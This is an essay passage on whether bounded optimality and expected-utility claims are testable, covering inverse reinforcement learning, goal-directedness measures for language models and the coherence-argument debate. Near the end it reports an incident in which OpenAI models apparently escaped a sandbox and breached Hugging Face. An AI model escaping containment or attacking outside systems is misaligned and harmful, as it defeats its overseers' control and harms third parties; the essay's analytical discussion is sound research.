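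The same reasoning applies to longer lists of constraints. The hypothesis that an agent has exactly the constraints on a list makes two claims, that it has all of them and that it has no others. If the agent has all of them, evidence will eventually show it. Evidence will also eventually reveal any others, because they will make the agent do worse than the best program for the listed constraints. Fleig-Goldstein compares this to fitting a curve, where a researcher should start with a straight line and add a bend only when the data rule the line out. Under the right assumptions, a researcher who always prefers the hypothesis with fewer constraints will reach the true hypothesis and keep it.

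### What the argument assumes

The hypotheses must be ordered so that each includes all the constraints of the one before. A mind with limited memory is less constrained than one with limited memory and limited energy. But Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a mind limited only in memory and one limited only in energy are not comparable. The argument therefore doesn't help a researcher choose between them, though researchers often face such a choice. Icard, for example, could explain people's mistakes by the resources needed for particles, the resources needed to remove noise, or a different environment.

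The argument also requires that making one observation never prevents making another. A person who has learned a list can't go back and learn it another way, so researchers must keep finding new people who share the same basic mental structure. The argument therefore supports conclusions about people in general but not about one individual.

Constraints must also persist, meaning that researchers never have to remove one they have correctly identified. Fleig-Goldstein ensures this by tying each constraint to a particular task and environment. A memory limit remains a constraint on recalling long lists even if it does no harm elsewhere. But researchers can misidentify a constraint. Sanborn and colleagues, for example, replaced Anderson's rule of always keeping the most probable grouping with a random choice. Practice can also remove a limit that was once real.

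Finally, we must be able to list the hypotheses from fewest constraints to most, and to recognise when an agent does worse than the best program for a given set of constraints. Rahnev's objection that nobody can compute the best program is a problem here. People also make occasional slips, so one wrong answer may not show that a person has a lasting limit, though it does refute the idea that they never make mistakes.

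Even if all these assumptions hold, the researcher can't tell when they have found all of the agent's limits, because evidence can show that an agent has certain limits but can't prove that it has no others. The argument is therefore a reason to investigate possible limits in one order rather than another, but not to believe that the current list is complete.

### Does this answer the objection?

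Fleig-Goldstein's argument concedes that the bare claim is vacuous, since it is true of every agent.

A claim of bounded optimality can be tested against behaviour if it specifies the agent's limits. For example, "This person is optimal, and their only constraint is that they can hold one grouping in mind" is false if they do worse than the best one-grouping program. Making this claim amounts to specifying a machine and then claiming that the person makes the best use of it. It remains testable as long as the researcher doesn't respond to every failure by adding another limit and still calling the original claim correct.

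Fleig-Goldstein warns that treating the poor performance itself as the constraint would make the idea empty. A constraint should instead specify when performance suffers, such as when a list has more than a certain number of items. Such a constraint can be wrong, because the person may fail on shorter lists or succeed on longer ones.

But one constraint in Fleig-Goldstein's own example is harder to defend: "Too few samples are used given available metabolic resources." This describes a mind that has enough energy to do better and doesn't use it. Such a mind is not bounded-optimal in the ordinary sense. If misusing a resource counts as a constraint, the word "optimal" no longer separates agents that use their resources well from those that waste them.

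The earlier paper lists possible reasons for a mismatch, including bad data, a wrong utility function, a missing cost, a poorly calculated optimum and, last, a wrong general assumption of optimality. But the later paper defines a constraint so broadly that this last reason could never apply. A researcher can use the broad definition to search for limits, or a narrower one to test whether people use their resources well, but has to decide which before looking at the results.

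### Signs that a revision has emptied the claim

Revising a model after it fails is normal in science, and many revisions are improvements. These are reasons to suspect that one has only protected the word "optimal":

- The only evidence for the new limit is the mismatch that prompted it. A researcher can fix this by using the limit, unchanged, to predict something else.
- The limit just restates the failure. "People can't hold more than one grouping in mind" has consequences for other tasks, but "people have a constraint that makes them sort these 16 objects this way" doesn't.
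- The limit is a bad use of a resource and not a shortage of it, like drawing too few samples when there is energy for more.
- Its size changes from task to task, and nobody has measured anything that would explain the change.
- The opposite result would have been just as easy to explain. If people had behaved as though they kept ten particles, a researcher could have said that particles are cheap. Writing down beforehand which results would count against the model helps to prevent this.
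- Each failure leads to a change in a different part of the claim, first the machine, then the prior beliefs, then the goal.
- The revised model allows more results than the old one without predicting any of them more precisely. Charging a model for the length of its description is one way to check this.
- Nobody can name a result that would lead them to say the agent is not optimal.

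## Judge explanations inferred from behaviour alone

Sometimes an observer can see only what an agent does, and has to infer the machine, the environments that shaped the agent and the payoff from that behaviour. Computer scientists study an easier version of this problem called *inverse reinforcement learning*. A reinforcement learner receives a reward at each step and looks for the policy, or agent function, that earns the most. In the inverse problem, the observer knows the policy and has to infer the reward from it.

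### Many rewards for one walk

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assume that the observer knows the environment and that the agent acts optimally. Even then, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, just as a constant utility function makes every program bounded-optimal.

Other rewards usually fit too. Suppose there are three rooms in a row, A, B and C, and an agent that always steps right until it reaches C, where a wall stops it. Each room gives a fixed reward per tick, and each tick of delay makes a reward count for 10% less. As Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, the agent's policy is optimal if each action leads to a state at least as valuable as any alternative would. (A state's value is the total reward from there on if the agent keeps to its policy.) This gives one condition for each room:

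In A: 0.9·r_C + 0.1·r_B ≥ r_A

In B: 1.9·r_C ≥ r_A + 0.9·r_B

In C: r_C ≥ r_B

A reward of 1 in C and nothing elsewhere meets all three conditions. So does a reward of 0.8 in A, nothing in B and 1 in C. The observer can't tell whether the agent likes A nearly as much as C or not at all, but can rule out a reward in A alone.

Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the most. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this assigns all the reward to C. They also add a penalty that, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favours rewards that are zero in most states. These are reasonable ways to pick one reward, but they aren't evidence that the agent doesn't like A.

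### A planner and a reward

People don't always act optimally, so *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) doesn't assume they do. It describes a person as a reward function, R, and a *planner*, p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) is the person's actual policy. The paper assumes the observer knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help.

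Any reward function then fits, because the planner might produce the same policy whatever the reward. These four pairs all fit the agent that walks to room C:

| Planner | Reward | Why the agent walks right |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best policy | 1 in room C | It wants to be in C |
| Chooses the worst policy | −1 in room C | It wants to avoid C and does the worst possible job |
| Always walks right | 0 everywhere | It ignores the reward |
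| Considers only the next action | 1 for each step to the right | It wants to step right |

The second pair is an example of a general construction. For any planner p, there is a reversed planner that maps each reward function to the behaviour p would produce for its negative. If p and R fit the observed behaviour, the reversed planner and the opposite goal, −R, fit it just as well, because the two minus signs cancel.

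This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help the person. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about a helper who knows nothing about the reward function. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Preferring the simplest planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any program that outputs a fitting pair needs only one more short instruction, applying the planner to the reward, to produce the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few instructions also turn the policy into a planner that always follows it, paired with a reward of zero, so this empty explanation is close to the simplest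 possible. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original, since it adds only two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair we would consider correct is much more complex than the empty ones, so preferring simplicity would count against it. That pair would have to specify the size of every human bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but even without it, simplicity can't identify the goal, because a goal and its opposite are almost equally simple.

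Taking running time into account doesn't help either, because a planner that always follows the policy takes about as long to run as the policy does.

### The machine in the planner's place

In bounded optimality, the machine and the environments together correspond to the planner, because given a utility function they determine which programs are best and so, apart from ties, how the agent behaves. A machine that can run only one program corresponds to the planner that ignores the reward. A utility function that rewards one exact history corresponds to the reward for stepping right.

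The planner that chooses the worst policy has no such counterpart on a machine with a real choice of programs, because a bounded-optimal program gets the highest score its machine allows. But the observer can still reverse the goal by also changing the environments. If the agent wants to avoid C, and the environments are corridors with C at the left end, then walking right is optimal on the same machine.

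Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls with a very strong hand. Only one possible hand of Bob's could beat hers, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice may want the money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two explanations give Alice opposite goals and different ways of estimating who will win, but both predict that she calls.

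Independent evidence can help us choose between such explanations. If we know C was at the right-hand end of every corridor where the agent learned to walk, we can reject the reversed explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann consider explaining people's biases in this way, by applying resource-rational analysis to ancestral environments. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

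Ho and Griffiths (2021) are more hopeful in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*. They recommend resource-rational models to engineers who need to predict people's decisions, and point out that these models can also help infer people's goals. Such inferences are more convincing when researchers have tested the model on tasks with known payoffs, because the unknown goal then can't have influenced the choice of model.

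### Watching the agent in several environments

If the agent is known to act optimally, experiments can reveal much more about its rewards. In the three rooms, an experimenter could offer the agent a choice between staying in A forever and a lottery that sends it permanently to C with probability q and otherwise to B. If its rewards for A, B and C are 0.8, 0 and 1, the agent should prefer A until q exceeds 0.8. If only C gives it any reward, it should take the lottery at any q above zero.

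Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing optimal behaviour under all possible rules of movement removes this kind of ambiguity. Only harmless ambiguity remains, such as whether every reward has been multiplied by the same positive number. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list the assumptions such experiments need. The agent must be able to see everything relevant, maximise its utility perfectly and pursue the same goal in every new environment, and the experimenter must be able to design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think language models are unlikely to meet these assumptions.

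Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a planner that ignores the reward can also specify what to do in every new corridor.

Even when the goal is known, behaviour in one environment may reveal little about behaviour in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows that the AI wants patients to recover and that it has correctly learned how well each treatment works for its usual patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients taking a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

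In their example, 40% of the usual patients already have that blood pressure. For them, the first treatment always works and the second works half the time, which contributes 20 percentage points to the first treatment's lead across all patients. But the observer can't tell from the data what the AI expects for the other 60% once the drug changes their blood pressure. Those patients could shift the comparison by up to 60 points in either direction, so the AI may believe that the first treatment is anywhere from 40 points worse to 80 points better, and the observer can't rule out either choice.

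If 90% of the usual patients had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, the first treatment would be at least 35 points better. The observer could then be sure that the AI wouldn't choose the other one. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the AI in further environments narrows the range. They also consider bounded agents that reliably reject an option only if another is better by some minimum amount. If that minimum were 40 points, a guaranteed lead of 35 would not let the observer rule out either treatment.

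Bellot and colleagues show that the observer can't rule out any choice when the AI knows that part of the environment has changed, but nobody has specified how. They show the same when the AI has learned to pursue something other than recovery, and the observer knows nothing about how that goal relates to recovery.

### Charging an explanation for its length

An observer can distinguish a good explanation from a contrived one by counting the bits needed to state each. Suppose an agent makes 100 yes-or-no choices, which take 100 bits to list. In a language chosen beforehand, the observer needs 40 bits to specify a machine, a set of environments and a goal. The bounded-optimal program for these matches all but two or three of the agent's choices, and another 20 bits are enough to identify the exceptions. The whole explanation therefore takes 60 bits, 40 fewer than listing the choices.

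A description of an environment built to reward exactly those 100 choices is no shorter than a list of the choices. It has to include the list, which takes at least 100 bits, plus a few more bits for the rewards. A description of the one-program machine is no shorter either, because it also has to include the list.

Every record of 100 binary choices is optimal for some machine, environments and goal, but very few records have an explanation that saves 40 bits, describing the choices in 60 bits or fewer instead of 100. There are 2^100 possible records, and at most 2^60 of them can have descriptions that short, as long as no description is the beginning of another. Someone who chose by tossing a fair coin would therefore have at most a 1 in 2^40 chance, or about one in a trillion, of producing such a record, however many explanations the observer tried.

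Short explanations are also useful for prediction. The observer can give each explanation a starting weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits, and predict with the weighted average. As observations accumulate, explanations that predict badly lose weight. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the standard guarantee for this method. For a 40-bit explanation, the average's total log loss is at most 40 bits higher than the explanation's own, however many choices the agent makes.

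But this doesn't identify a unique goal. The reversed planner and reward take only a few more bits to state and make exactly the same predictions, so no further observation of the agent can distinguish the two explanations. The difference doesn't matter for predicting this agent, but it does for helping it or for knowing what it would do with a better machine. An agent that wants to reach C might use a new shortcut on the left if it could search for one, while an agent whose only goal is to step right would not.

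As with AIXI's prior, lengths also depend on the coding language. Changing languages adds at most the length of a program that translates between them, but that program could be longer than 40 bits, so a 40-bit saving may depend on the choice of language. For example, someone could design a language with a one-bit code for the rigged environment.

More data can make the choice of language less important. Suppose the same explanation covers 10,000 choices, with exceptions just as rare as before. It saves 10,000 − 40 − 2,000 = 7,960 bits, so a change of language that adds a few hundred bits hardly matters. But more data doesn't separate a goal from its opposite, because both explanations have the same exceptions. Their total lengths differ by only a few bits, so a different language could reverse which one is shorter.

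### Agents and devices

A short explanation may work only because the behaviour has a simple pattern. If someone says "yes" 100 times, "always says yes" describes the whole record, and adding that "yes" is the best answer for some goal only makes the description longer. An explanation with a goal shows that optimality is useful only if it does better than explanations without one.

Orseau and colleagues make this comparison for an object moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. As a "device", the object reacts to what is in front of it and to its last move. As an "agent", it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest path, with occasional errors. They give the two kinds of description equal weight at the start and calculate how probable each makes the object's movements. We can convert these probabilities into bits and compare them with a plain list of moves, which takes two bits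 per move because there are four directions:

| What the object did | Plain list | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 50 bits | 26 bits | 54 bits |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 132 bits | 121 bits | 104 bits |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 200 bits | 204 bits | 208 bits |

The agent description saves 28 bits for the object that took a roundabout route to the blue balloon, so behaviour can be evidence of a goal even when it is far from optimal. Neither description saves any bits for random movement. Another object set off towards one balloon and then went to a different one. Describing its movement took 93 bits when it was treated as a device and 133 when it was treated as an agent with a single goal. Treating it as an agent that could occasionally change its goal took only 44 bits, including the bits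 needed to allow for the change.

These results depend on a known environment, four possible goals and a simple kind of device. If devices can be any computer program, a device can include a planner and a goal. Describing the object as an agent can then be shorter than describing it as a device by at most the length of the planner, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising computing time, which gives devices that plan a large penalty. But if agents can still plan without a penalty, almost everything may look like an agent, so they suggest counting the length of the goal twice. Such choices affect whether the object counts as an agent.

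The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a definition of agency that considers the complexity of an agent's beliefs as well as its goal. Roughly, a policy counts as directed at a goal, given some beliefs, if every policy that does at least as well is much more complex than the goal and beliefs together. A strong chess program could qualify, because the rules and aim of chess are short but playing well takes a long program. The rigged environment doesn't make a policy qualify, because beliefs describing that environment contain the policy's whole list of choices and so are at least as complex as the policy.

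### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score an agent by how much better than random guessing we can predict its behaviour if we assume it is pursuing a certain goal. For each level of success at that goal, they take the most random policy that achieves that level. They then use the policy that best predicts the agent's behaviour to calculate the score. They call this score maximum entropy goal-directedness.

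In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its score is 0.19, or 0.28 bits per choice. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69, or 1 bit per choice. Over 100 of the first mouse's choices, knowing the goal would therefore save about 28 bits, minus the bits needed to state the goal.

The measure doesn't penalise goals that take longer to state, so it needs another way to exclude contrived ones. Every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for some goal defined over its own actions. The AI researcher Rohin Shah makes a similar point about utility functions over histories. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting goals to other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text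 it produces would not be very informative.

The score also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. A mouse that always runs away from cheese scores 0.69 for wanting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative when an agent does worse than chance. This is sensible, but a negative score wouldn't show whether the mouse dislikes cheese or is bad at finding it.

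One of their experiments shows how the measure can favour the wrong goal. They enlarged the area of a grid where an agent received its reward, and calculated the optimal policy each time. The score for the real reward fell as the area grew, because more policies earned a high reward. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares, as if only those were rewarded.

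Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. And if the mouse does find a piece of cheese and eats it, that doesn't show whether it wanted that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure is zero for any goal the agent can't affect. This seems right, because every policy then does equally well and the goal doesn't help predict what the agent will do. Determining how specific the goal is seems harder. Replacing the cheese with bread would help tell some of the possibilities apart, but each new description of the goal may need another experiment. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system, but an observer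 can accept that and still use the model to make predictions.

### Goals in language models

We can usually make a reasonable guess about an animal's goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating explain much of what animals do, while researchers still disagree about what drives language models have, if any. If an observer is unsure of both a model's beliefs and its goals, many combinations of the two will fit its behaviour. It is also hard to check what a chatbot says against what it does, because in an ordinary conversation it only produces text.

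Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, avoid part of this problem by giving the model a goal. They test its abilities separately and calculate how well it could do if it used them fully. Its score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 is close to bounded optimality, except that the limit is set by the model's measured abilities instead of its machine. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can first measure the blocks as often as it likes, but its instrument is imprecise. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model's measuring skill would allow 17. If its towers average 16.5 centimetres, it scores 0.75.

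Most of the models tested in March and April 2025 scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both appeared to fall slightly short on some tasks. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task. These results are evidence that the models weren't making full use of their abilities, but the scores depend on adding up abilities that the researchers tested separately. If a model finds it difficult to combine several skills, the calculation overestimates what its machine can do.

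Arghal and colleagues also gave a model its goal, but looked inside it for evidence of its beliefs. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to reach a marked square on a grid. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer who saw only those moves might infer that collecting keys was one of the model's goals. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games and similar text to associate keys with progress.

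The researchers then trained a small neural network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the larger model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The larger model may therefore have been pursuing its goal with an inaccurate map of the grid.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because two of the four directions on an open grid are often equally good, so even a random move has a fair chance of being right on some map. Across all moves, the real grid also predicted the model's choices better than the reconstructed map did. The reconstructed map did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but that also lets more moves count as right.

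Still, the map gives the observer evidence about beliefs that the moves alone don't provide, as asking students about a typical pharaoh's reign did. To show that the model uses the map, researchers would have to alter the map and see whether the moves change as predicted. In preliminary tests, Arghal and colleagues could change the model's choices only by altering all of its layers at once.

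## Compare the objection to utility functions over whole histories

The simpler claim that an agent maximises expected utility has a similar problem. It means that the agent takes whichever action has the highest expected utility given its beliefs, and it involves no machine or limit on computation. AI researchers have argued for years about whether this claim rules out any behaviour. Their dispute helps show how much of the trouble with bounded optimality comes from the utility function and how much comes from the machine.

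### A robot that only twitches

*Coherence arguments* are meant to show that sensible agents maximise expected utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. This person would pay a penny to swap an apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and another to swap the pear for an apple. They would then have an apple, as they did at the start, and three cents less.

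Some people concluded that a very intelligent AI would not have such weaknesses, so it would maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals. That would make it dangerous if its goals were even slightly wrong.

In 2018, the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that the step from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals is invalid. Take any policy (agent function) and define a utility function over whole histories:

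U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one the policy would take, and 0 otherwise

The policy gets a utility of 1 whatever the environment does, and no policy can get more, so it maximises expected utility. This is true even if the policy only makes a robot twitch, or always picks the option labelled "A". Neither behaviour seems to involve a goal. Shah thought people probably would build AI systems that pursue goals, but he didn't base this on any theorem about utility.

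Shah's own version gives the agent a point for each matching action, which doesn't always work if an action can end the run. Suppose a policy shuts the agent down at tick 3 of a possible 10, but would keep working if it got past that tick. An agent that follows the policy gets three points. An agent that skips the shutdown but otherwise follows the policy gets nine, so the policy isn't optimal. A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed this out in a comment and fixed it by giving no points after the first mismatch.

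This kind of utility function is useless for prediction. Suppose the twitching robot is a set of motors connected to a random number generator, and it breaks down on Thursday. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might have collected spare parts to prevent this. The random robot did not, so the observer has to say that it most valued the history in which it broke down on Thursday. But nobody could have written down that utility function on Wednesday. One commenter compared this to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

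### If only the outcome counts

The construction works because the utility function can depend on the agent's actions. Suppose instead that it depends only on the final state of the world. A commuter at North station can take a train to the beach or to the museum, and chooses the beach. At South station, the same commuter has the same choice and takes the train to the museum. The first choice is optimal only if the beach is at least as good as the museum, and the second only if the museum is at least as good as the beach, so both can be optimal only if the two places are equally good. If the whole journey matters, the commuter may like going to the beach from North and to the museum from South.

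A person can choose between the three pairs of fruits in 2³ = 8 ways. Six of these match a ranking of the fruits, and the other two are circular. If each choice shows a strict preference and only the fruit matters, the claim that the person maximises utility rules out the two circular patterns. With ten kinds of fruit there are 45 pairs and 2^45 possible patterns of choice, but only 3,628,800 rankings, so the claim rules out all but about one pattern in ten million. If utility can depend on the whole history, the claim rules out none of them.

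*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* relies on the same restriction, giving rewards only for final states. If earlier rewards could take any value, we could make any policy optimal by rewarding each of its actions enough to outweigh all later rewards. *coherence of caches and agents* likewise treats utility over end states as the interesting case, because any system maximises some utility function over whole trajectories.

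The restriction fails if the final state includes a record of what the agent did. In a chess tournament, players write down their moves. If the scoresheet is part of the final state, a utility function over final states can reward any sequence of moves.

It also fails if the observer may choose the agent's beliefs. The commuter might care only about reaching the beach but believe that the beach train from South always breaks down and that the museum is the next best thing. Dogmatic priors work the same way, with a belief in hell in place of a contrived utility function.

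Making utility depend only on the final state can also be too strict. A mail sorter has to finish before the next letter arrives, and a chess player may want to win without cheating. Russell and Subramanian let utility depend on the whole history partly so that it could account for deadlines. One compromise is to let utility depend on how long the agent spends in each state but not on which actions it took there. But any of these choices needs to be justified, because expected utility theory applies equally well to states and to histories.

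### Was it the same pear?

The philosopher James Dreier discussed this problem in a 1996 paper on rational preference. Someone who seems to choose in a circle can always reply that the options weren't the same. The pear they turned down for an apple on Monday isn't the pear they chose over a quince on Tuesday. Philosophers call this *fine individuation*, describing options in so much detail that no two choices ever involve the same one.

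Sometimes the reply is good. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021), a traveller pays to fly to Paris and then home. The airline hasn't exploited a circular preference, because the traveller wanted to visit Paris and come back. Similarly, a polite guest may consistently take a pear from a full bowl but leave the last one. But if any difference between two options may matter, no choices can violate the axioms, and Dreier concluded that individuating options so finely threatens to make the axioms trivial.

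Dreier proposed asking people whether they saw the options as different. If someone says a pear is the same option whatever the day and whatever else was on offer, their choices really are inconsistent. This is a sensible test, and like asking students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, it uses evidence other than the choices. It works less well for people who invent a reason afterwards, and it doesn't work for a twitching robot.

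### Possible and useful descriptions

Ronny Fernandez replied to Shah that whether we *can* describe something as maximising expected utility matters less than whether doing so is a *good idea*. It may be a good idea because it saves work. Most of us would predict a chess program's next move better by looking for a strong move than by working through the program's code by hand. It may also be a good idea because it gives a shorter description. The twitching robot's description isn't any shorter this way, because a program can predict the robot just by printing "twitch" over and over.

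Shah objected to using the first of these ideas in arguments about danger. Many people find it easiest to think of their laptop as wanting things, but this reflects how little they know about laptops and is no reason to fear them. One reply was that a mouse also counts as an agent by this definition, and mice aren't dangerous. The danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the system is under its best description.

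Shah's objection has less force against the second idea, because the length of a description depends on the language but not on what the observer knows. But Fernandez has replaced the original claim with a more demanding one. Everything maximises some utility function, but the shortest description of an agent doesn't always include one, and an observer would have to measure some descriptions to find out whether it does.

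### Pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, but objects that Shah's argument is about logical possibility when we should care about probability. A claim that is consistent with every behaviour can still give us reason to think some behaviours are much more likely than others.

Suppose, in the fruit example, we are 90% sure that a person cares only about which fruit they get, and consider all six rankings equally likely. In the other 10% of cases they care about the whole history, and all eight patterns of choice are equally likely. The chance of a circle is then 0.1 × 2/8 = 2.5%, compared with 25% for someone who tosses a coin for each choice. The claim rules out no pattern but makes a circle ten times less likely. Grace is right that such a claim is informative, but all the information comes from the 90%, which is an assumption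 about what people want and doesn't follow from the idea of maximising utility.

Grace also argues that coherence restricts combinations of behaviour and *internal* preferences. For example, two parked cars each have a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit and talk, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

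Another example is an AI assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner ends up paying $6 a week for evenings only. Some utility function rates this sequence above all others. But if the assistant chooses by weighing money against gym access, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. Both the assistant and the people who made it then have a reason to change how it chooses.

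Grace expects such changes to make agents more consistent versions of what they already were. An assistant that pays inconsistent prices for gym access will probably settle on one price rather than come to value this exact sequence of purchases. It would also waste less, so it would probably pursue its goals more effectively.

It isn't clear how strong this pressure is. According to AI Impacts, an agent will reform itself only if it notices the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, wants to fix it, and can change its own preferences. Otherwise, the pressure may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Grace points out that humans still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years.

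The argument depends on a fact about the agent's internal workings, so it can't support a claim based on behaviour alone. It also requires a way to tell which internal mechanisms count as preferences, and Grace admits that this isn't entirely clear. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that the argument needed an explanation of what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility, beyond behaving as if it did, more than it needed stronger claims about probability.

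### Better assumptions

In a review of Shah's essay, Vanessa Kosoy agreed that the claim is vacuous without further constraints. But Kosoy read the original argument more narrowly, as saying that *if* an agent has goals, expected utility is the right way to model it, and not as an attempt to derive goals from coherence. Kosoy suggested looking for a better setting and better assumptions for studying agents that have goals, and later proposed the measure of agency that compares a policy's complexity with that of its goal and beliefs.

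*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also adds assumptions. It starts from preferences over histories and introduces an axiom that makes it possible to express a goal as rewards received along the way. How much such a result rules out depends on what the rewards can be based on. Rewards based only on the latest percept and action can still make constant twitching optimal, by rewarding every twitch. But if the percept never changes and the agent's actions don't affect the world, the best action is the same at every tick, so these rewards can't make one particular irregular pattern of twitches the only optimal one.

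Another reviewer argued that the claim is trivial only if we choose a trivial idea of what the agent is trying to save or achieve. For example, a bacterium searching for food has limited energy, so a coherence theorem may make predictions about how it swims that could be wrong. Shah largely agreed, because it is often obvious what counts as a resource for a particular system. Shah was objecting to the abstract argument that an AI must have goals just because it is intelligent.

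The co-author who corrected Shah's construction also made a physical objection. Most policies have no pattern, so an agent could follow such a policy only by looking up each action in a table. The table would soon be larger than the universe, so nobody could build the agent.

With two possible percepts, a table that covers 39 ticks has about 1.1 trillion entries. At one bit per entry, it takes up about 137 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. A table that covers 300 ticks would have about 4 × 10^90 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So the objection rules out most policies over long runs. But as Shah replied, it doesn't rule out the twitching robot, which needs hardly any memory. The objection is about what a machine can do, so it adds a feasibility condition to the claim but doesn't restrict the utility function any further.

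### Training on outcomes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings had popularised coherence arguments, resumed the dispute in the second half of 2026, commenting that Shah's objection missed the point. Yudkowsky argued that if training grades an AI on later outcomes, it will penalise any circular strategy. Evolution does the same to animals. Training would remove a preference for histories full of circular trades, even though an agent could in principle have one.

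Yudkowsky cited a recent break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a practical example. *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face* (Fadilpašić, 2026) had reported OpenAI's account on 22 July. According to Yudkowsky, the attack succeeded because the models hadn't formed arbitrary preferences over histories that would have made them too incoherent to carry it out.

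One reply divided the argument into two claims, that the agent cares about outcomes and that a very capable agent that cares about outcomes will behave dangerously. Training on outcomes is a good reason to believe the first claim, but that reason comes from how people build AI, not from a coherence theorem. Shah had said only that the argument needs such a reason. Others objected that people have long used "coherence arguments" to include arguments about training, so part of the disagreement was about what the term covers.

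The same commenter imagined a pretend stock market in a classroom where the students don't care about ending up with money. They want prices to show their favourite silly numbers, so they pass up easy profits. Someone answered that these students would soon run out of money, and that the few who traded sensibly would then set the prices. Both points seem right. The sensible traders win because the market rewards making money, and they would lose a contest for the silliest price.

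Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to expect fewer contrived goals in AI systems trained on outcomes. It doesn't rule them all out, because trainers can grade only what happens during training. Suppose one agent wants to win at chess, and another wants to win except on a board with green squares, where it wants to resign. If no training game uses a green board, both get the same grades. Training may still favour the simpler goal, but not because of the outcomes. And if the trainers also grade each step of the agent's work, they may teach it to care about its own actions.

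The break-in may show that trained models can pursue an outcome persistently. It isn't evidence that "maximises some utility function" is an informative description, since that would have been equally true if the models had only twitched.

### Changing the scores or removing the rivals

An observer who may choose the environments for a bounded-optimal agent is doing almost exactly what Shah did. Let f be the behaviour the observer wants to defend, and let m(h) be 1 if every action in history h matches f and 0 if any doesn't. Shah's utility function is simply

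U(h) = m(h)

In environments that punish every departure from f, a history is worth g if every action matches and b if not, so its utility is

b + (g − b) · m(h)

This ranks every program in the same order as Shah's utility function does if each percept sequence has the same probability in both cases.

Restricting utility to outcomes doesn't solve the problem if we can still assume any environment. If an arbiter awards the point to whoever resigns first, resigning earns the point, so a player who cares only about points will resign. But we can test the claim that a chess program plays under this rule by reading the tournament's written rules, whereas nobody can check in the same way whether an agent has a contrived utility function over histories.

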